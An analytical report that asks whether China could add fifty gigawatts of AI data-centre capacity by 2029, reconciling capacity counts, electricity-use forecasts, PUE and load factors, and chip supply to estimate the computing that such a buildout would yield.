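# Could China add fifty gigawatts of AI data-centre power by 2029, and how much computing would it yield?

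## What fifty gigawatts means, and how power becomes computing

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers that train AI models and run them for users. Owners usually give its size in electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran together at full load, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. In a 2026 forecast, China adds around 50 GW of AI data-centre power by 2029.

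The question arises because China has ample electricity and too few AI chips. China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures in The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*. In the same article, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, predicts that the world, except for China, will soon make "more chips than we can turn on". US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, although *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports (BIS), opened Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Beijing wants a domestic supply at every layer, from silicon to finished models, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

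### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a data centre running at 1 GW for a full year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). This figure is useful because builders announce data centres in gigawatts, while electricity planners forecast their consumption in terawatt-hours. AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026) reports a forecast by Pei Shanpeng, a director at the Chinese generating company State Power Investment Corp. Pei expects the annual consumption of China's data centres to rise by 300 to 500 TWh between 2026 and 2030. Dividing by 8.76 shows that this is equivalent to drawing an extra 34 to 57 GW around the clock.

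That range includes fifty, but it is average power draw, and it covers every kind of data centre. Sites rarely draw their full rating. If they averaged 70% of it (an illustrative assumption), the same growth would take roughly 49 to 82 GW of new data-centre capacity.

Generating capacity and data-centre capacity are also easy to confuse. Both are measured in gigawatts, but the first is the most a power plant can put out and the second is the most a site can draw. The 543 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2025 could not power ten times fifty gigawatts of data centres, because much of it was solar and wind, which produce their full rating only some of the time. A 1 GW solar farm that averages 15% of its rating yields about 1.3 TWh a year, whereas a 1 GW data centre running at 70% uses about 6.1 TWh. (Both percentages are again illustrative.) Operators also don't like to cut back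 when there is less sun, because, as Pei notes, they want to run such expensive processors as hard as possible.

A data centre's IT power is the power available to its servers, storage and networking, and its facility power is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so at a PUE of 1.25, overhead adds a quarter to IT power. Chinese targets from 2024 call for an average PUE below 1.5, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes 1.11 for a large new site, in line with what the big American cloud companies report. At PUEs between 1.11 and 1.5, fifty gigawatts of facility power leaves 33 to 45 GW for IT. If the fifty gigawatts were IT power instead, a PUE of 1.25 would bring grid demand to 62.5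 GW.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the enormous amount of arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series are the main examples in China. Each has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most leading chips also have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the logic dies that feed them data. When the memory cannot keep up, the logic dies sit idle. HBM is scarce in China, which limits both how many chips its companies can make and how good those chips are.

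Because accelerators differ so much in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's total processing performance (peak operations per second times the number of bits in each operation) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 equal 880,000 H100e, or about 0.6 each.

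The measure counts only theoretical peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, software and the type of work, which can shift a comparison in either direction. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth, so the gap should shrink on work limited mainly by memory bandwidth. Software widens the gap again. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

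### Where the fifty comes from

The fifty-gigawatt figure comes from a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis (no relation), whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029 alone. Dylan Patel called that "completely reasonable" and said that foreign chips could account for part of it.

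Dylan Patel's forecast of 50 GW in 2029 is steep even by the other numbers he gave in the conversation. He expects the world to add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, about 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. China's share is now below 10%, or under 3 GW this year. He estimated that China would have at most 30 GW of AI computing in 2028, with 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips arriving that year. Adding 50 GW in 2029 would more than double China's fleet in twelve months and make up about half of the world's additions. Unless imports filled much of the gap, domestic chip supply would have to grow at least fivefold in a year. Patel expects Chinese manufacturing to "hockey stick", but he gave no calculation for the 50 GW.

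Adding fifty gigawatts in total between now and the end of 2029 is a weaker claim. For example, additions of 5, 15 and 30 GW over three years would be enough.

The claim is milder still if it covers all data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a building-by-building count from September 2026 that Dylan Patel also co-wrote, puts China's delivered fleet at over 24 GW, including both AI and ordinary facilities. It lists another 20 GW or so of projects with delivery dates and about 30 GW of announced ones. Counting every type of data centre and every announcement therefore already gives more than fifty gigawatts, though announced projects can be delayed or cancelled. Differences in definition like these probably explain much of the 15-fold spread the paper notes in published estimates of China's capacity.

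Rystad Energy forecasts that all Chinese data centres together will pass 60 GW by 2030. AI and high-performance computing (large scientific and engineering calculations) would make up 48% of that capacity, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad*, an article on the same forecast. That is about 29 GW in total, less than Dylan Patel found it reasonable for China to add in 2029 alone.

Developers call a data hall delivered when the building and its power supply are ready, even if no chips have been installed.

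Chinese cloud companies also lease data centres in other countries. Everlyn and colleagues expected that leasing to approach 4 GW by 2029, not counting the chips these companies rent from Western clouds. Their September estimate predates a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s, so even a small cluster would cross it. Sites abroad were never going to supply most of the fifty gigawatts, and they will probably now supply less than the September estimate implied.

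The most useful interpretation to test is fifty gigawatts of facility power at AI data centres inside China, delivered and equipped with chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029. Dylan Patel did not say whether he meant IT power or facility power. Using facility power makes the target easier to reach, and it is what the grid has to supply.

### From power to effective compute

Effective compute is the computing that a fleet of chips delivers on real work. If there are enough chips to fill the halls, it follows from power:

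**effective compute = (facility power ÷ PUE) × share of IT power for AI systems × compute per watt × share of time busy × share of peak performance achieved**

ChinaTalk works through the first steps for a hypothetical 400-megawatt site. Dividing the 400 MW by a PUE of 1.11 gives 360 MW of IT power. Ordinary processors and storage use 48 MW of that, leaving 312 MW, or 87% of the IT power, for AI systems. That is enough to run 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, each of which links 384 Ascend chips and draws about 600 kilowatts.

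Compute per watt has to count the power of the complete system, because a chip's rated power is only part of the power needed to run it. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of chips by 2.5 to estimate the power of the whole facility. At a PUE of 1.25, that factor implies that each watt of chip power needs another watt of IT power for networking, other processors and so on. Dividing IT power by the chip's rating alone would therefore give about twice as many chips as the hall could run.

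The last two terms turn peak performance into delivered work. ChinaTalk puts the share of time that processors are busy at about 80% in training and 40% in inference (running finished models for users). Even a busy chip falls short of its peak. ChinaTalk assumes that large training jobs perform about 200 operations for each byte the chip fetches from memory, while Nvidia's H200 would need 417 to run at full speed. On that assumption, an H200 reaches a little under half of its peak, before counting network delays between machines. According to Epoch AI, the choice of inference software alone can change the performance of identical hardware by more than a factor of ten.

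The second limit is chip supply, which is the number of chips available times the H100e of each. The smaller of the two limits determines how much computing the buildout yields. A buildout is power-limited if it lacks the electricity to run all its chips, and chip-limited if it lacks the chips to use all its power. The table calculates both limits for one 100-megawatt hall, using only invented numbers.

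| Step (invented numbers) | Weaker chips, plentiful | Stronger chips, plentiful | Weaker chips, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| IT power at a PUE of 1.25 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Power for AI systems (75%) | 60 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Compute per kilowatt | 0.5 H100e | 1 H100e | 0.5 H100e |
| Peak compute the power can support | 30,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e | 30,000 H100e |
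| Peak compute of the chips available | 40,000 H100e | 80,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e |
| Smaller of the two | 30,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e |
| Effective compute (busy 80% of the time, at 50% of peak) | 12,000 H100e | 24,000 H100e | 4,000 H100e |

The hall is power-limited when chips are plentiful and chip-limited when they are scarce. When it is power-limited, chips with twice the compute per watt double its output. When it is chip-limited, the 10,000 H100e on hand draw only 20 of the 60 megawatts set aside for them, so a second hall would add no computing. Compute per watt also matters much less then, because there is spare electricity and inefficient chips only raise the power bill.

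Dylan Patel discounted the forecast, saying that fifty gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips would be worth about twenty gigawatts of American ones. PUE and the share of power going to AI systems should be fairly similar in both countries, so the factor of 0.4 has to come mainly from compute per watt and from how much of their peak performance the chips achieve. ChinaTalk's 400-megawatt comparison of the CloudMatrix 384 with an Nvidia system from the same period gives a ratio of about 0.5. Patel also assumes there are enough chips to fill fifty gigawatts.

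In late 2026 most observers think chips are the main limit on China's AI computing. Goldman Sachs names domestic chip production as the near-term constraint on Chinese data centres and considers power much less of one. Everlyn and her co-authors likewise describe an industry largely free of power constraints but whose chip supply is hurt by export restrictions. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centres sit idle, partly for lack of advanced chips. This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it seems, because ChinaTalk also blames demand that has yet to arrive, and Everlyn and her co-authors attribute the high vacancy to overbuilding by an industry that grew up serving small retail customers, even as AI capacity ran short.

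Dividing fifty gigawatts of facility power by Epoch's factor of 2.5 leaves 20 GW for the chips themselves, enough for roughly 20 million chips at about one kilowatt each. Epoch expects 1.5 million from Huawei in 2026. Dylan Patel expects Chinese factories to make "many millions" a year by 2028, and imports would add to that.

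## Counts of data centres built, under construction and announced

Everlyn and colleagues checked more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators individually for their September 2026 count, which puts China at over 24 GW delivered and about 50 GW more in the pipeline. SemiAnalysis, which published the count, puts the United States at 56 GW by the end of 2026, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region at about 15 GW, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 14 GW combined. China therefore has the second-largest fleet in the world, a little over two-fifths the size of the American one.

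Five companies use more than half of China's data-centre capacity. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* gives SemiAnalysis's figures for the end of 2026: 5.3 GW for ByteDance, 3.9 GW for Alibaba, 2.4 GW for Tencent, 1.1 GW for Baidu and 1.0 GW for Huawei, a total of 13.7 GW. ByteDance, the private company that runs the Doubao chatbot, occupies about a fifth of the national capacity and rents nearly all of that space. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will make about $100 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from about $35 billion in 2024.

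### How analysts count data centres

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* follows each site from bare land to running servers, using different evidence at each stage. Property records and permits show a developer assembling land, and satellite photographs then show grading, foundations and steel. Once the roof is on, analysts estimate the site's capacity from the size of its generator yard and cooling plant. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much power they can draw. Utility filings show when the site gets electricity. Finally, analysts check the total against estimates of chip shipments.

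This seems to work well a year or so ahead. When reports claimed that half of the US data centres due in 2026 were late or cancelled, SemiAnalysis replied that its end-2026 forecast had moved by only about 1% in six months for sites that the big North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for leased sites.

The Chinese count is probably less certain than the American one, which draws partly on freedom-of-information requests. ByteDance, the largest tenant in China, publishes no annual report for US investors, several of the biggest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the documents are in Chinese. Everlyn and her co-authors say they hold their Chinese data to the same building-by-building standard.

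SemiAnalysis counts critical IT power, which it defines as the maximum power of the IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, the 24 GW in the Chinese count would need about 30 GW from the grid.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement between published figures comes from whether they count IT power or facility power. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) estimated that "electricity capacity" for Chinese data centres would rise 30% in 2025, to 30 GW. Rystad Energy puts installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and 40 GW at the end of 2026. If Goldman and Rystad mean facility power, which neither states, their 2025 figures are close to what the SemiAnalysis count implies. Rystad's 2026 figure is still well above what that count implies, and reconciling the two would require a PUE of about 1.67, which is higher than official targets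 allow.

Other forecasts leave out empty halls. The Swiss bank UBS counts utilised IT power, the part that customers have taken up. According to GMT8 Press' *UBS* (2026), UBS expected in June that this would grow by 4.0 GW in 2026, 5.8 GW in 2027 and 6.7 GW in 2028, to reach 31 GW. Subtracting these additions leaves 14.5 GW at the end of 2025, less than half of Rystad's figure for that date.

The gap widens again when a forecaster counts only AI data centres. In November 2025 Ken Liu of UBS said that China planned 5 to 6 GW of them over the next three years, against 40 to 45 GW in the United States (reported in Zhang 2025, *UBS Lifts China Power Demand Growth Forecast to 8%*). Rystad's broader AI category makes up 39% of installed capacity, or about 15.6 GW, at the end of 2026.

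*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure, estimating that China will have only 2.5 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2030. The figure is low because the study applied a strict rule about evidence. The researchers listed 9,946 data centres worldwide from public documents. They examined 451 candidate sites and found direct evidence of AI hardware, AI work or purpose-built infrastructure at 181, then trained a model on features such as rack density and liquid cooling to find similar sites. They classed sites with too little public evidence as unresolved and left them out. They also marked down projects still at the planning stage.

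This approach lets anyone trace the result back to documents, but it misses a lot in a country where operators publish little. Two campuses in one Chinese city, both described below, should together have about 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2027, which would be 60% of the study's 2.5 GW for the whole country in 2030. The study's figure is therefore better understood as a minimum.

| Source | What it counts | Capacity in China |
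|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | All delivered data centres, IT power | Over 24 GW, September 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | All data centres, electricity capacity | 30 GW, end of 2025 |
| Rystad Energy | All installed data centres | 32 GW, end of 2025; 60 GW by 2030 |
| UBS, in GMT8 Press | IT power that customers use | 14.5 GW, end of 2025 (derived); 31 GW by 2028 |
| UBS, in Zhang | Planned AI data centres only | 5 to 6 GW more within three years of November 2025 |
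| Xie and colleagues | AI-oriented sites with public evidence | 2.5 GW, 2030 |

The estimates for 2030 alone range from 2.5 to 60 GW, a 24-fold spread, compared with the fifteenfold spread that Everlyn and her co-authors found. Hardly any of this spread comes from disagreement about which buildings exist. The SemiAnalysis count is the most useful for the fifty-gigawatt question because it uses site-level evidence and separates finished halls from planned ones, though it doesn't separate AI halls from the rest.

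Rystad's forecast includes only projects that developers have already announced, and Rystad expects more to follow. As a result, its figures imply that China adds 8 GW in 2026 and then only about 5 GW a year until 2030, which would be an odd slowdown in the middle of an AI boom.

### Ulanqab

Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). In October 2026, Olcott and Wu reported in the Financial Times that 89 data centres had been built or planned there. Developers like the city's cheap electricity, its short distance to Beijing and its cold climate, which cuts the cost of cooling.

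Estimates of the capacity companies have committed to the city range from about 10 GW (Rystad) to about 15 GW (an unnamed executive who spoke to Olcott and Wu). Either would be a large part of fifty gigawatts, but some of these commitments run far past 2029. The data-centre company VNET, for example, is building its large campus there as part of a 10 GW programme that lasts until 2036, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

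The city now uses much less power than the 10 to 15 GW committed. Caixin cites the local statistics bureau, which recorded 4 TWh of electricity use by internet data services in the first half of 2026, up 85% in a year. That is an average draw of about 0.9 GW, or 6% to 9% of the committed capacity. Finished halls that are not yet full explain some of the difference, but most of the capacity must still be at the planning stage or under construction.

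Estimates of how long a data centre takes to build vary with the starting point. Olcott and Wu give 12 to 18 months for many data centres in Ulanqab, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States. Caixin gives 6 to 12 months for China generally and 100 days for a modular data centre, assembled from factory-made sections. The 100-day figure is probably unusual, because Chinese developers rarely build in a fully modular way. Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) found in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that this is because developers have so much labour available.

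Epoch AI's satellite record of the VNET campus is more informative, because it follows the same site for more than two years. Workers began clearing land in March 2024. By Epoch's estimate the first building, with 38 MW of IT power, was running by July 2025, and four buildings with 221 MW were running by December. Since then the campus has added nothing. Workers cleared the land for a second group of buildings in late 2024, but had not finished the structures by mid-2026. Epoch now expects them to take about two years from clearing to operation, against roughly one year for each building in the first group. It projects 700 MW for the third quarter of 2027. (Epoch infers when a building starts running by adding three months of fitting-out to the date when the structure looks complete, so these dates are approximate.)

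The Galaxy campus, also in Ulanqab, is at the fastest end of the range. Envision, a Chinese group best known for wind turbines, owns the campus and is building it for two large internet companies. Tan and colleagues toured the site in September 2026 and reported that Envision had delivered the first 120 MW in August, within a year and at a fifth of American costs. Envision plans 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, close to the roughly 820 MW that Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* gives for the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas.

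To finish the planned 800 MW on time, Envision has to deliver the remaining 680 MW in about sixteen months, more than four times the pace of the first phase. This may be possible, since it can build several phases at once. The rest of the campus was already a busy construction site when the SemiAnalysis team visited, and according to a local report, nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 data-centre projects in the surrounding industrial zone.

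### What the buildings cost, and what fills them

Edison, in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that puts Galaxy's construction cost at under $3 million per megawatt. Goldman Sachs estimates that building in Ulanqab is about 20% cheaper than in large Chinese cities, according to Olcott and Wu. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the VNET campus at $8.4 billion for 221 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt, which must be mostly chips and other hardware. If the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates are roughly right, the building and its power equipment make up less than a tenth of the cost of a working AI data centre, so low construction costs reduce the total only slightly.

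Fifty gigawatts of facility power is 40 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25. As a rough estimate, the buildings would cost up to $120 billion at Galaxy's price. Buildings and hardware together would cost about $1.5 trillion at the VNET campus's price, or $500 billion a year for three years. That annual figure is five times what ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will invest in 2026, and their budgets also cover things other than AI data centres in China. The multiple is very uncertain, because state-owned carriers and Huawei also invest and hardware prices per watt could change a lot by 2029. Still, investment would have to grow enormously even if chip supply were unlimited.

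Developers earn little on the buildings. Asianet Newsable's *China AI data centres shift focus from expansion to returns* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a landlord who supplies only a powered building earns a gross return of about 5% on capital. Tan and colleagues also found thin returns, and suggest that many newcomers have other reasons to build. Envision, for example, gets a buyer for its own electricity and equipment. Sean's *GDS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that GDS, one of the largest independent landlords, will do about 12 billion yuan of construction in 2026 but pay out only 8.5 billion, leaving its suppliers to wait for the rest. GDS says that the change affects only the timing of payments and that its plans have not changed.

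### How fast China would have to build

Adding fifty gigawatts of facility power in the three years to the end of 2029 means adding nearly 17 GW a year, or about 13 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25. Goldman's estimate of 30% growth to 30 GW implies that China added about 7 GW in 2025, and Rystad's figures imply 8 GW in 2026. Both figures cover data centres of every kind. If Goldman and Rystad are counting facility power, China would have to double its total rate of building and use all the new capacity for AI.

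The jump is larger when counting only AI data centres. If the 3 GW at the top of Dylan Patel's estimate for 2026 is treated as IT power, China would add 40 GW over the next three years only if additions nearly doubled each year, to about 6 GW in 2027, 11.5 GW in 2028 and 22.5 GW in 2029. Most of the fifty gigawatts would arrive in the final year, so a delay of a few months could push a large part of it past the deadline.

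UBS's forecast is much flatter, with customers taking up 12.5 GW of IT power across all kinds of data centre in 2027 and 2028 together. Even if all of that were for AI, China would still need another 27.5 GW in 2029, about four times UBS's figure for 2028. The energy research firm BloombergNEF expects the running IT capacity of Chinese data centres to more than double in five years, according to Inc. Russia. Doubling a fleet of 24 GW would add only 24 GW, including ordinary data centres.

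To reach the target of 40 GW of IT power by the end of 2029 from SemiAnalysis's 50 GW pipeline, developers would have to finish 80% of that capacity, for example all the projects with delivery dates and two-thirds of the rest. If the original forecast's fifty gigawatts meant IT power, they would have to finish all of it. Some of the dated projects may be finished too late, because SemiAnalysis's delivery schedules run to 2032.

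This also assumes that every project is for AI. Rystad's figures imply that AI and high-performance computing account for about two-thirds of the capacity that China will add between the end of 2026 and 2030. If the same share applies to SemiAnalysis's pipeline, finishing all of it would add about 33 GW of IT power for AI, or 41 GW of facility power. The projects known in September 2026 are therefore probably not enough to reach 50 GW, even if none are cancelled.

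I don't think this rules the target out, because China builds so quickly.

A Chinese developer who needs about a year to build a hall can announce it in 2028 and open it in 2029, so a list from 2026 will miss many of the sites that open at the end of the period. In the United States, where power connections and construction take longer, a similar list would be closer to an upper limit. However, some of the listed Chinese projects will not be completed. Beijing now requires central approval before construction starts on large projects, to stop speculative and duplicate building, and in some regions a grid connection takes longer than the building itself, according to Inc. Russia's account of the BloombergNEF research.

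### Are the halls empty?

A rising number of data centres is a poor guide to growth in computing if many existing ones stand empty. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, published in May 2026 in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reported that utilisation at some western Chinese data centres was as low as 20 to 30%, against an official target of more than 60%. The article attributes this to local governments competing for projects with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent, often in places with poor network connections and few customers.

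Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, cite a state-run newspaper's report on a computing centre more than 20 km outside a western city, where servers filled less than half of the racks and were busy less than 30% of the time. TechRadar relayed local reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle.

Much of this evidence is old, and the reports overlap. TechRadar's article counts more than 500 announced projects and at least 150 finished ones at the end of 2024, and Irene and Nick cite nearly 150 in operation and nearly 400 in progress at about the same time. Both counts probably cover the same wave of state-backed centres, which developers planned before AI demand in China took off. The reports also use "utilisation" for several different things, including the share of racks with servers in them and the share of time that servers are busy, so a hall with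 full racks can still have low utilisation by the second measure.

SemiAnalysis accepts that vacancy is high industry-wide but disputes that the AI halls are empty. Everlyn and her co-authors say that developers are building and filling AI data centres very quickly. Tan and colleagues reject the claim that Inner Mongolia is full of empty halls, but they left the supporting data for a later report. SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors and suppliers, so the landlords' own accounts are a useful check.

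VNET had 1,127 MW of wholesale capacity (whole halls or buildings let to one large customer) in service at the end of September 2026, and customers were using 797 MW, or 71%, down from 74% a year earlier (VNET 2026). GDS measures the share of its floor area in service that customers use. It reported 77.3% in March (GDS 2026), and Sean gives 81.2% for the third quarter. These rates are far above the 20 to 30% in The Strategist's article. But both companies mainly serve large internet and cloud companies, and neither is typical of a computing park that a local government built in the hope of attracting tenants.

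A fast-growing data-centre operator will always have some empty space because customers take time to move in. GDS's customers take 12 months on average, according to MarketBeat's *GDS Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, and their contracts require them to pay whether or not they use the space. VNET added 344 MW in the year to September. If it delivered the halls evenly through the year and its customers also fill each hall steadily over 12 months, about half of that capacity, or 172 MW, would still be empty, which would account for roughly half of VNET's 330 MW of unused space. GDS expects its utilisation to drop to between 70% and 80% for a while as new halls open, even though customers have already signed for 91.3% of the area under construction.

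Chip supply may explain some of the remainder. In July 2026 Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce, according to World Journal. This fits the pattern of halls that tenants have signed for but not filled. It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from chips, because GDS's contracts normally allow a year for moving in, and its utilisation rose over the year despite the shortage. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Olcott and Wu that he saw no risk of overbuilding because demand was accelerating. He asked instead whether the data centres could get enough chips.

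UBS's forecast implies that customers across China will be using about 18.5 GW of IT power at the end of 2026. That is 77% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 24 GW of delivered capacity, between the figures for VNET and GDS. If the two estimates cover the same data centres, about 5.5 GW is empty. Some of that space could take AI chips before developers finish another building, but many of the older halls were built for small retail customers and may not have the power and cooling that dense AI servers need.

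## Forecasts of how much electricity the data centres will use

Most energy forecasters avoid the gaps in project lists by estimating how much computing customers will want, or how many servers manufacturers will ship, and converting the estimate into annual electricity use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. Its *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) forecasts data-centre electricity use mainly from the industry's own projections of server shipments, taking into account demand and supply constraints. The US Department of Energy's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) uses the power that servers draw to calculate the annual electricity use of IT equipment, and then the total for the whole data centre.

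For example, using invented numbers, suppose manufacturers ship a million AI chips, and each chip and its share of the server and network draw up to 2 kilowatts. That is a maximum of 2 GW of IT power. If the servers average 70% of their maximum, they draw 1.4 GW. A PUE of 1.25 raises this to 1.75 GW, so the fleet uses about 15 TWh a year. Errors compound, so if the number of chips, the power per chip, the average load and the PUE are each 10% too high, the result is 46% too high.

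Forecasting electricity use from demand for computing is even harder. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A forecaster has to guess the net effect.

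Rystad Energy is an exception, because it converts its list of announced projects into electricity use.

### The forecasts for 2030

China's National Energy Administration (NEA), which plans the country's energy supply, has the highest figures. In May 2026 it said China's computing centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national electricity use, according to *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (廖, 2026). Wang Hongzhi, the head of the NEA, expected this to grow by more than 100 TWh a year and reach about 800 TWh in 2030, around 6% of the national total.

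In *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh*, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that consumption will quadruple to 774 TWh by 2030. That is more than South Korea uses now, according to Business Standard's *China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030* (2026), which dates the forecast to 25 August 2026. Thirteen months earlier, the firm's base case was 479 TWh, about as much as France uses, according to Flowers and Thompson's *Powering China's data centres*.

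Two other forecasts are far lower. Rystad Energy expects 289 TWh in 2030, according to Invezz's *China data center capacity to double by 2030 driven by AI, HPC* (28 April 2026). In April 2025 the IEA expected China's data-centre consumption to rise by about 175 TWh, or 170%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 278 TWh in 2030.

### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

The NEA's 800 TWh, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, is an average draw of about 91 GW. Wood Mackenzie's 774 TWh is about 88 GW, and Rystad's 289 TWh is about 33 GW.

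The fifty-gigawatt forecast is for 2029, so these figures need interpolating. If consumption grows by the same percentage each year, going from 170 TWh in 2025 to 800 TWh in 2030 takes growth of about 36% a year:

**170 × 1.363⁵ ≈ 800, so consumption in 2029 ≈ 800 ÷ 1.363 ≈ 587 TWh**

That is 417 TWh more than in 2025, or an extra average draw of about 48 GW.

According to Rystad, data centres used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gives the national total as 10,368 TWh, so data centres used about 124 TWh. If their use grows at a steady rate from there to 289 TWh, it will be about 244 TWh in 2029. That is 120 TWh more than in 2025, or an extra average draw of about 14 GW.

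These increases start from 2025, but this report tests the version of the forecast that covers late 2026 to the end of 2029. Annual totals also understate the year-end draw, because a growing fleet draws more in December than in January. Reading the same curves at the end of 2026 and the end of 2029 corrects for both problems. The draw then rises by about 47 GW on the NEA's path, from about 31 GW to 78 GW, and by about 12 GW on Rystad's. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so the simpler calculation is good enough.

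The assumption of steady percentage growth matters more. If consumption instead rose by the same 126 TWh each year, it would reach 674 TWh in 2029, and power draw would be about 58 GW higher than in 2025.

### Load factor

A data centre's load factor is its average power draw divided by its installed capacity. Load factors are always below 100%, so a fleet that draws 48 GW on average needs more than 48 GW of capacity. The IEA points out that owners fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Load factor also depends on the type of work. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) reports that training draws consistently high power, while inference power rises and falls with users' daily activity and often has a low average.

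Rystad's figures imply a load factor of 44% in 2025 (14.2 GW of average draw on 32 GW of capacity) and 55% in 2030 (33 GW on 60 GW). Both are slightly too low, because Rystad gives capacity at the end of the year, and a hall that opens in December adds little to that year's consumption. Huang and colleagues cite a forecast that American data centres will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, equivalent to 74 to 132 GW of capacity at a load factor of 50%. The research firm BloombergNEF expects the overall utilisation rate of data centres to rise from 59% to 69% over a decade, according to Inshorts' *AI use to push data-centre power demand to 300% by 2035*. The 70% used for illustration so far is therefore high for a national fleet, though it could be about right for busy AI halls.

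The 60% utilisation target in the Chinese government's 2024 action plan for data centres refers to the share of racks with servers in them, not to the load factor. If 60% of racks are full and their servers average 70% of rated power, the load factor is 42%.

The table converts each forecast into the capacity China would have to add between 2025 and 2029, at load factors of 70% and 55%. It assumes steady percentage growth, and most of the 2025 figures are derived from the forecasters' growth rates or shares.

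| Forecast | Use in 2025 | Use in 2030 | Added average draw, 2025 to 2029 | Added capacity at 70% load | Added capacity at 55% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA, May 2026 | 170 TWh | 800 TWh | 48 GW | 68 GW | 87 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, August 2026 | 194 TWh | 774 TWh | 45 GW | 64 GW | 82 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie in Flowers and Thompson, July 2025 | 218 TWh | 479 TWh | 22 GW | 31 GW | 40 GW |
| Rystad Energy, April 2026 | 124 TWh | 289 TWh | 14 GW | 20 GW | 25 GW |
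| IEA, April 2025 | 121 TWh | 278 TWh | 13 GW | 19 GW | 24 GW |

These figures are for facility power and cover every kind of data centre. Under the two highest forecasts, China would add more than fifty gigawatts by 2029 at either load factor. Under the Rystad and IEA forecasts, it would add at most half that.

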